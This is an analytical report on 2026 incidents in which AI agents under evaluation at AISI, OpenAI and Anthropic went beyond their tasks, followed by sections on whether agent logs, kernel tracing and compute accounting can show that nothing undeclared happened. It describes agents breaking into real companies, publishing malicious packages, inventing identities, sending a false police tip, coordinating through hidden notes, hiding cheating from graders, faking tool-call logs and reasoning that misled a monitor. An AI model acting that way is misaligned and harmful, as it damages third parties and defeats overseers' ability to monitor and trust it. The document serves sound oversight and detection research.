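At AISI, the equivalent alert came on the morning of July 28, 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, describes 122 test runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that it had submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. They stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

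The agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, had also invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Agents had sent real people messages meant to get them to run malicious code. One agent had left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used those notes. The earliest of these actions was on July 25, so discovery took at most about three days.

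The discovery was quick, but it depended partly on luck. AISI allowed internet access, so an outgoing connection wasn't suspicious in itself. The alert went off because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have finished its run unnoticed. The alert also identified only one run, and AISI needed the transcripts to find the other nine.

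### Three weeks from the first alert to the explanation

OpenAI received an alert much earlier in its incident, and staff traced it to the right evaluation during the first investigation. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is OpenAI's reconstruction of the events, which involved an evaluation called ExploitGym. The evaluation's 898 tasks test whether a model can develop a working attack on a software vulnerability. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access but could get software packages from a shared internal server. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

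In May, before the evaluation, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on the package server, at first to ask for missing files. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet through the server. Around that time, an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued until the agents' heavy use brought the server down late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders discovered that the agents had administrator rights. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the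 agents' credentials, rebuilt the server with the known vulnerabilities fixed, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

By July 8, agents were on the internet again. They had inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of its production systems and took private data and code.

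Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its own data. On July 19, a separate alert at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity on its internal systems. This activity wasn't part of the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the account that the agents used for storage.

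Each company had a record of one end of the break-in, and they linked the two records by finding items that appeared in both. They made this link 12 days after the agents regained internet access and 23 days after the June 27 alert. It could have taken longer without the unrelated activity that set off the July 19 alert.

### Searching old transcripts

OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations for signs that Claude models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cyber evaluations. By the second day, it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs.

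All three cases occurred in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package on PyPI. The package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the last case, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, then scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application.

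The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before the review. By the time of its July 30 report, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own transcripts.

On September 9, Anthropic reported that its first selection of transcripts for review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents. These runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems.

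The first selection was an expected set, though it listed places to look rather than actions to confirm. Anthropic relied on an AI agent's search to find the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The reviewers checked only these runs, so even a perfect reading of every transcript would have missed the January incident, which was not among them.

The search was also circular. The incidents happened because people were mistaken about which environments had internet access, and the search for them started from a belief about which environments could have it. A second collection of transcripts, assembled for another purpose, exposed the gap in the search.

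Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. These included all of its Frontier Red Team's transcripts, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and subagent logs. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

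This design is much better because it starts from what the transcripts contain rather than what people believed about the environments, but it can still miss incidents. The collection covered many but not all non-cyber evaluations, and a run whose transcript showed no sign of internet access would not have gone to the second stage. The scan found four known incidents again, which is reassuring but not enough to estimate how many unknown ones it missed.

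### The false police tip

The September search focused on serious break-ins. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these actions significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and said their real-world impact was minimal.

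The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, says that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form to claim that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

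The instructions for this test addressed extra actions only by listing forbidden ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the model was never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The list did not rule out submitting forms in general. Like an antivirus program's list of known threats, it did not cover what nobody had added to it.

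The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. But the spam mark didn't show that the sender was an AI model under test. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

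### The cases compared

The last column gives the time from the first relevant action to the milestone named in each cell, because the accounts don't all record the same one.

| Case | What the agent was supposed to do | Surplus | What revealed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Alibaba | Complete computer tasks, with unit tests for code | Network probes, a remote-access connection, cryptocurrency mining | Cloud firewall alerts, matched with tool calls by time | Violations recurred over several runs before the team made the link |
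| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Develop working attacks on set vulnerabilities | Forbidden internet access and a break-in at Hugging Face | An alert about other activity, then credentials found by both companies | 12 days from renewed internet access to the link; 23 days from the June 27 alert |
| AISI | Retrieve protected data from a simulated network | Malicious code, false identities, messages to real people | General monitoring of outgoing traffic | About three days at most |
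| Anthropic, three incidents | Retrieve a flag | Break-ins at three organisations | A review of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's announcement | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, January incident | Retrieve a flag | Break-ins at third parties | Collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| Anthropic, police tip | Invent and perform tasks on random web pages | A false tip about a homicide | Anthropic's investigation of its evaluations and internal use | 81 days until Anthropic notified the police |

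In most of these cases, the evidence was already in a transcript before anyone looked for it. That may partly reflect how people found the cases, since an action that left nothing in any transcript and set off no alarm would not be in the table. The table therefore can't show how common such actions are.

### Was it the network, the task or the model?

The simplest explanation, misconfigured internet access, fits Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents but not the other cases. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is hard to dispute because the models used a connection that was already open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access. OpenAI had network restrictions in place, but the agents got past them by exploiting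 previously unknown flaws.

Models with an open connection can also act differently. Opus 4.7 and the internal research model both recognised that the company they were attacking was real, but Opus 4.7 continued and the research model stopped. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it went on attacking in most of the replays that Anthropic ran from around that point.

The evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour is fairly strong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one, so difficulty predicts the behaviour well. But the unsolved tasks may not all be impossible, and agents worked longer on difficult tasks, which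 gave them more time to explore. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model reason, the more likely the model was to join the message board.

In the January incident at Anthropic, the model found that its target was no longer accessible and tried to abort the task. It tried seven more times, but the task never ended. Simple determination to win does not easily explain this behavior. In some runs at AISI, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But some agents acted outside the scope even when they had the instructions they needed, so AISI treats the faulty prompts as only part of the explanation.

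Anthropic changed its mind about the models' role in its three incidents. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend), because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

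Several experiments prompted this reversal. Anthropic showed each tool result from the PyPI incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model noted that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of replays. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

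These results suggest that Mythos 5 read the evidence in whichever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning and recklessness. They don't fit an honest mistake about where it was. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause in training. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

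AISI's results also differ by model. Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions in nine of its 43 runs, a figure repeated in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The groups are small, and the faulty prompts may not have been evenly spread among them, but internet access was open throughout the test, so it can't alone explain a gap this large.

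The most plausible account combines these explanations. Agents looked for another route when a task was blocked or very difficult, an open or breakable connection made one available, and the model's training affected whether they stopped. Fixing any of these problems would probably have prevented some of the incidents.

### How much does one-sided scoring explain?

One-sided scoring explains the most about the delay in discovering Anthropic's flag-capture incidents. The transcripts contained evidence of attacks on real companies for months, but the scores gave no one a reason to read them. Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A ceiling check would also have been unusually easy to write. The runs were not supposed to have any internet access, so the check could have failed any run that made even one successful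 outside connection, without anyone having to predict what kind of attack might follow.

AISI would have found such a rule harder to write because its agents had permission to use the internet. The rule would have needed a list of approved sites, and a list meant for downloading tools could easily have included GitHub, where the worst of the activity took place. The test result didn't reveal that activity because the scoring was one-sided, but this delayed its discovery by only a few days, since it was caught through a channel outside the test.

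In the OpenAI case, one-sided checks explain very little of the delay after June 27. By then, OpenAI had an alert, had traced it to the evaluation and knew that agents were using a package server to communicate. But it had no rule that this kind of extra activity must stop the run. OpenAI wrote that the significance of the messages hadn't been apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and that some early signals could have led to a quicker reaction. The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began, so the decision to let the run continue probably mattered more than any gap in the scoring.

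The grading in ExploitGym wasn't entirely one-sided either. Agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs to hide from the automated grader that they had obtained a flag by cheating, which would make little sense if only the flag counted. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received. But a check on how an agent got the flag covers only the steps that led to it, and much of what the agents did on the package server wasn't part of those steps.

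A monitor that reads transcripts for extra actions can still miss them if it accepts the agent's explanation. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts after the fact, on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

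The police tip has the least to do with scoring, because the gap was in the instructions. Testing whether the model had performed its example task would not have helped, since submitting the form was arguably the task it had invented. For ROME, unit tests would have passed working code however much cryptocurrency the agent mined, so the score could not have exposed the mining. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to side effects of tool use during training, but doesn't establish that the mining ever earned the agent a higher reward.

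Scoring can also help to cause extra activity, and OpenAI provides more direct evidence of this. It trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to change a post's update time to a particular value, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent gained full control of the machine and used it to change the time. A check on the final value passes this run, and the reward reinforces whatever the agent did to get there.

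OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that such probing increased during one of the training runs for the model most responsible for the Hugging Face incident. This doesn't prove that the rewards caused the break-in, but it is a credible account of how a one-sided score could produce an agent that looks for ways out of its environment.

Anthropic's training data is less conclusive. A classifier flagged about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes for mild forms of biased reasoning, in which the model acknowledged a constraint and then justified bypassing it. The most common justification, found in 42% of the flagged episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check whether the model had followed the constraint. In one episode, the model reasoned that force-restarting a program technically broke its instructions, but that the grading covered only the final state of the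 file. The share of flagged episodes did not rise during training, so Anthropic concluded that its training environments don't directly encourage this reasoning.

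## Can an agent's log show that nothing else happened?

An agent's log can show that the agent did something extra, but not that it did nothing else. Similarly, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could find only what the transcripts contained. To rule out extra actions, an investigator needs an independent record that covers every route by which the agent could have acted.

### How an action reaches the log

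A language model only produces text. To run a command, it writes a request, and a surrounding program called the harness runs the command and returns the result. The harness normally writes the log entry too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the log in all 16. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. In the other three, the harness wrote to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

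A harness can lose information through ordinary design choices. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5. SWE-agent never ran the missing calls, so these gaps hide only attempted actions.

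Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. The faulty records looked as complete and orderly as the others, and the team noticed the gaps only because it had kept a separate record.

### What one logged command can set off

Even a harness that logs every tool call may not log what the call sets off. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an agent had to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then used a command that looked like a build step to read a system file listing user accounts and send it to an outside server. If a script contains such a command, the log may contain only one successful call to run the script.

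The script can also start other programs, known as child processes, which write nothing to the harness's log. In a test in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an unrelated program on the same machine later read. Langfuse, a logging tool for AI applications, recorded the agent's own events but not the read, because nothing connected the second program to the agent's trace. A child process can also detach from the agent's session and keep running after the program that started it exits.

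Some actions happen long after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds a malicious script to a Linux machine's list of hourly jobs. An hour later, the machine's scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. The agent's log contains, at most, the edit to the job list.

A log entry can also be false. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident developed ways to make a tool call appear to run one command while it ran another.

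### What sequence numbers and hash chains prove

The usual response to doubts about a log is to make it harder to alter. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls, has a typical design. Each entry has a sequence number, the hash of the previous entry, and its own hash. If *eᵢ* is the content of entry *i* and H is the hash function, then

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *i*, *eᵢ*).

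Changing the content of entry 5 changes *h₅*, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 6. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and can report whether the first break is a missing number, a link to the wrong predecessor, or content that doesn't match its hash.

Checking the chain does not detect the loss of its newest entries. If the newest three of 100 entries disappear, the first 97 still have consecutive numbers and correct links. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, deliberately produced this loss in a system that stores permissions for tool calls. A database setting let the system send out each decision before its record was safely on disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs and lost the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. Every chain still passed verification.

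Somebody with full control of the log can also rewrite all of it and compute new hashes. Giving an outside party a copy of the latest hash at regular intervals defends against this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that publishes a 32-byte code for each batch of events on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. In the paper's tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering without a false alarm. An append-only log that the company runs itself is weaker because a reader still has to trust the company, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes.

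| What went wrong | Sequence numbers | Hash chain | Hash chain with outside copies of the latest hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes an entry from the middle | Detect it, unless someone renumbers the rest | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone changes an entry's text | Miss it | Detects it | Detects it |
| The newest entries disappear | Miss it | Misses it | Detects it if an outside copy covers them |
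| Someone rewrites the whole log | Miss it | Misses it | Detects it for entries older than the last outside copy |
| An action never enters the log | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it |

Only the last row matters for extra activity. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness "an explicit non-goal" because their recorder protects only the events that reach it. Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a hash chain to a harness called aider and making aider write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

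Sequence numbers can reveal an omission if something other than the harness assigns them. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders for calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegated tasks. Each recorder numbers everything that passes through its channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap. The numbering can't reveal an action that uses none of these channels, because no recorder assigns it a number.

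### Why stronger protection of the same log doesn't help

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that an agent's log can't show that nothing else happened, however good its cryptography is. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails that a person approved. In the other, it sends the same two emails and an unapproved third, which its software leaves out of the log. Both histories produce identical logs, including the signatures and hashes.

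Any rule that uses only the log must therefore return the same result for both histories. The result "a person approved every email" would be wrong for the second history, and "some email lacked approval" would be wrong for the first, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable" for both. Outside copies of the hashes don't change this, because they are copies of the same entries.

The proof assumes that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them, and that independent records are accurate. Under those assumptions, refuting a claim is much easier than supporting it. One email that the agent definitely sent refutes the claim that a person approved everything, if a complete list of approvals doesn't include that email. Supporting the claim requires independent records in which any unapproved email would have appeared.

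Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that sends all its outgoing mail through a gateway. The agent's signed log has three external emails with attachments, and the gateway's log has four. The fourth is a discrepancy, but nobody can tell from the two logs whether the agent sent it by an unlogged route, the agent's log lost the entry, or a human user sent it from the agent's account. Zhao and colleagues call that email "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender.

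### Keeping a second record outside the harness

A harness can leave events out of its log, but it still has to call the model and act on the machine. Dai and colleagues recorded both from outside. A proxy server stored every request to the model and every reply, and a separate program listed the processes started and the files changed. They then compared this outside record with the harness's log in both directions. An item found only in the outside record is an omission from the log, and an item found only in the log is a fabrication or an altered entry.

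They tested the method on records after removing, changing or adding one item in each. In the strictest test, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for fabrications flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set, the method found 109 of 115 alterations, but when it allowed only the exceptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of those false alarms occurred because the harness never sends a run's last tool result back to the model, so the model traffic doesn't include it.

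AI models that read the records without the ledger did much worse. Two of the three detected 49% of the alterations, and the third detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the clean records. This strongly favours comparing records mechanically. But the experiment mostly tested whether the harness's record matched its exchanges with the model. It didn't measure how often the method would catch a permitted script that also does something else.

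### Recording from the operating system

To record what a script does, the recorder has to work below the harness. Linux has a facility called eBPF that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever a chosen event occurs. AgentSight uses eBPF to collect system events, such as program starts, file openings and network connections, and the messages between the agent and its model. It reads outgoing messages before they are encrypted and incoming messages after they are decrypted.

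Zheng and colleagues found that AgentSight made three programming jobs with Claude Code take 0.4% to 4.9% longer, or 2.9% on average. In the hidden-prompt test, AgentSight recorded the whole sequence from the web page to the outgoing file. It merged 521 events into 37, and a second AI model read these and concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't establish a detection rate.

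Recording an event is easier than working out which agent caused it. The kernel can record that process 4182 opened a connection, but not which instruction led it to do so. AgentSight looks for three clues: whether the process descends from the agent's own process, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model, and whether the event's details match a file name or web address in that reply.

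This method misses the hourly job. The scheduler starts the script, so the script doesn't descend from the agent, and it runs long after the time window closes. To keep the volume manageable, AgentSight also discards events from outside the agent's process tree before they leave the kernel, so it never records the script's connection. AgentSight covers only the process tree, just as a monitor with an allowlist covers only the listed processes.

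AgentLoupe instead gives each new prompt a numbered label, which passes to the processes the agent starts, the files they write and any process that later opens those files. The scheduler picks up the label when it reads the agent's script. In a test of the hourly attack, AgentLoupe traced the outgoing connection back to the exchange with the model that had produced the script. It added 4.5% to 8% to the running time of three jobs, somewhat more than AgentSight did on the same machine.

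Labels can spread too far, since a process that opens one labelled file may do many unrelated things afterwards. Bao and colleagues limit this by starting a new label at each prompt, but they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe makes a false link or misses a real one. Their evidence that tracing works is two case studies. Agent-Warden, which labels only processes and files, adds 0.2% to 3.5% overhead. It links a parent process to everything its child touched, even if the parent never used the result. It also misses files that a program maps directly into memory, and its file labels don't survive a restart.

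All these tools depend on a kernel that the agent doesn't control. That can't be assumed, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on a package server. The tools also cover only one machine. If an agent asks a cloud service to start a job, the local kernel can record only the network connection, and the job itself appears only in the service's records. A network log kept on separate equipment helps if the agent gains control of the kernel, and a firewall of this kind exposed the cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba.

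### Two lists of the same machine

Wang, Beck and colleagues at Microsoft addressed a closely related problem in *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (2005). Some malicious programs hid their files and processes by intercepting requests for a list and removing their own entries from the results. The researchers' tool listed the same items in two ways and compared the lists, a method called cross-view comparison. To find hidden files, it asked Windows for a list in the ordinary way and then read the disk's master file table directly. A file that appeared only in the table was probably hidden, and the tool could flag it without a prior list of the files that should be there.

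The tool found the hidden files of all ten file-hiding programs in the team's collection, which used six techniques between them. A scan took between 30 seconds and 7 minutes on seven machines and 38 minutes on an eighth, with no false alarms. Comparing lists of processes took at most five seconds.

To get a more trustworthy second list, the team restarted the machine from a clean CD, so that the malicious program wasn't running and couldn't interfere. Files that changed during the restart caused false alarms, usually two or fewer.

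Cross-view comparison fails if both views omit the same item. A program called FU removed processes from the kernel's list of active processes, which the tool's low-level scan read. The hidden processes were then missing from both views, and the tool found them only by reading a different part of the kernel's memory. The method also fails if the malicious program has enough control to falsify both views. If the program hides nothing, the views agree, so *Strider GhostBuster* (2004), the first report on the tool, suggests that not trying to hide is the best way to avoid detection.

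Wang and colleagues addressed that last problem by running their comparison from inside an antivirus scanner that had failed to find a known malicious program called Hacker Defender. If Hacker Defender hid from the scanner, the comparison exposed it, and if it didn't hide, the scanner recognised it. Agent monitoring needs the same combination. Comparing the harness's log with the kernel's record finds unlogged actions but misses harmful actions that appear in both, so somebody still has to check the logged actions against the expected set.

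### Reconciling 1,000 tool calls with 1,060 process starts

Suppose a harness logs 1,000 tool calls in a day, each of which should start one process, and the kernel on the same machine records 1,060 process starts. An investigator matches each call to a start by time, command and parent process. If all 1,000 calls have a match, 60 starts are left. The process tree shows that 48 of these are child processes of the matched ones, such as a compiler that a build command launched. The other 12, about 1.1% of all starts, are the residual.

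Subtracting the totals would also have given 60, but only because every logged call matched a start. If five of the logged calls had started nothing, perhaps because the system refused them, 995 calls would have matched and 65 starts would have been left over. The totals would still be 1,000 and 1,060, but after the investigator explained the same 48 starts, the residual would be 17 instead of 12. In general, if *m* logged calls started no process, the residual is 12 + *m*, and comparing only the totals misses *m* unexplained starts.

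The investigator knows which command started the 48 "explained" child processes, but not whether anyone wanted them to run. If the agent had sent out the account list from a build script, the program that sent it would probably be one of the 48. The investigator should therefore also check whether a build command normally starts programs of that kind.

The 12 processes may be harmless, since a maintenance job, another user or a badly set clock could explain any of them. The most useful evidence is which user account each process ran under, what started it, and who wrote the file it ran. If the scheduler launched all 12, nine from scripts that were on the machine before the agent and three from a script the agent wrote that morning, those three deserve attention first.

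Even a residual of zero would cover only process starts. A running program can send a file to another computer without starting a new process, so the investigator needs a separate comparison for network connections.

### Making unlogged actions fail

A system can be built so that an action doesn't work unless it is logged, instead of relying on a later search for missing entries. Certificate Transparency does this for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, which are issued by companies called certificate authorities. If an authority mistakenly gives an impostor a certificate for a company's domain, the company's own records don't show it, because the company never asked for it.

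Under Certificate Transparency, certificates go into public logs. Domain owners can search these logs for their domain name and compare the results with the certificates they requested. If they find extra certificates, they can ask the issuing authority to revoke them.

The owner's search can find only certificates that were logged. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling intend for browsers and other client programs to eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would effectively force authorities to log every certificate they issue. An impostor could then use an unlogged certificate only against programs that don't enforce the rule.

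A log may also issue a signed timestamp before it adds a certificate, promising to add it within a fixed time. According to the IETF's March 2021 draft of *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and a log that can't provide it has evidently malfunctioned.

Shaw tested a stricter order for AI agents, in which the record comes before the action. Before each tool call, the agent's software asks a separate service for permission. The service saves its decision to disk before it answers, and returns an error if it can't save it. In 70 runs with crashes, network failures and full disks, the service received 155,946 requests, and every decision it delivered was in the record. At low load, saving took about 45% of the server's time per decision. On a laptop, the service handled about 58 decisions a second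 for one customer.

The record lists decisions, not actions. In the same runs, 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting for them, so a logged permission doesn't prove that the call ran. The strict behaviour is also optional, and by default the product lets a call run and makes a note of it if the service doesn't answer.

The larger gap is that a script started by a permitted call runs without another permission check. Actions that reach outside the company can instead be checked as they leave. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mail gateway look for a recorded approval before it delivers each message, so that an unapproved email fails however the agent tried to send it. This works only if the gateway is the only way out. An agent that finds another route to the internet, as OpenAI's agents did through the package server, avoids both the refusal and the log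 entry.

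## How does compute accounting look for work that nobody declared?

Compute accounting compares the work that a data centre's AI chips could have done with the work that their operator reports. Its proponents mostly intend it for future agreements between states that would not take each other's word, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The reported jobs, or declarations, are the expected set. If an operator declares 40 jobs and inspectors confirm only that those 40 ran as described, they have made a floor check. They would get the same result if the chips had also run a 41st job.

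*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared jobs ran as described and that they obey the rules. They must also look for undeclared jobs on declared clusters, and for undeclared clusters. Checks on declared jobs start from the operator's own list, so they can't uncover anything missing from it, the same problem auditors face with completeness.

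A regime is only about as strong as the weakest of these tasks, because an operator who wants to break the rules will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 99% of false declarations but only 10% of undeclared jobs, they have about a 10% chance of catching a careful violator.

### The balance

The usual unit is the chip-hour, one chip for one hour. For a declared cluster, the balance is:

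residual = capacity − verified declared use − verified idle time

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips. Over a 720-hour month, its capacity is 7.2 million chip-hours. Inspectors verify 6.5 million chip-hours of declared jobs and 0.5 million of idle time. The remaining 0.2 million chip-hours are the residual, equivalent to about 278 chips running all month.

If the figure for declared use could be off by 3% in either direction, that error alone could be as large as 195,000 chip-hours. The true residual could then be anywhere from 5,000 chip-hours (7 chips running all month) to 395,000 (549 chips). So the residual may be almost entirely measurement error, or there may be nearly twice as much unexplained work as the balance shows.

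How bad this is depends on where the error comes from. If 100 jobs of equal size each have an independent 3% error, the errors partly cancel, and the total is off by only about 0.3%, or 19,500 chip-hours. If all 100 figures rest on the same wrong assumption about how fast the chips work, the errors don't cancel. The largest errors in compute accounting are probably shared in this way.

A residual can still be useful if it is small enough to rule out a violation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how an operator would argue that too few unverified chip-hours are left for one. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that, 200,000 chip-hours come to about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of a training run of 10²⁵. Even the top of the error range is only 6%, so this cluster's unverified chip-hours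 this month would be too few to break a rule against runs of 10²⁵ operations.

The argument is weaker when residuals from several clusters are combined. Ten such clusters would leave 24 million chip-hours unaccounted for over a year, enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Scher and Thiergart expect this problem to grow as developers get better at spreading one training run across many small sites.

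### Why operations and chip-hours give different answers

Rules about training runs usually set their limits in operations, and much of the difficulty comes from converting chip-hours to operations. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory, then recalculate them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when recomputation brought the chips' total to 1.5 × 10²⁵.

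An inspector who counts operations finds 0.5 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations, though they come from recomputation and the operator did nothing wrong. The inspector could allow for recomputation by accepting up to 1.5 operations for every declared one. But then an operator with enough memory to avoid recomputing could use the allowance for a secret job half as large as the declared one.

Counting chip-hours removes this discrepancy, since the chips were busy with the declared job the whole time. It creates another, because the inspector no longer knows how fast the chips ran. In the example above, suppose the operator says that the declared jobs took 6.5 million chip-hours at 30% of the chips' peak speed. If the chips really ran at 40%, the same jobs needed only 4.875 million. That leaves 1.625 million chip-hours for other work, equal to 2,257 chips running all month. This is eight times the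 residual, and it does not appear in the balance.

Baker and colleagues propose two ways to deal with this. One is to credit each declared job with only the chip-hours it would have needed at the best speed achievable in practice. Any hours claimed beyond that then show up in the residual, even if an honest operator really did reach only 30% utilisation. A count of active chips can't distinguish that operator from a dishonest one. They suggest giving slower operators technical help to reach the assumed speed, perhaps with compensation. This may be hard to do well, since a chip's utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

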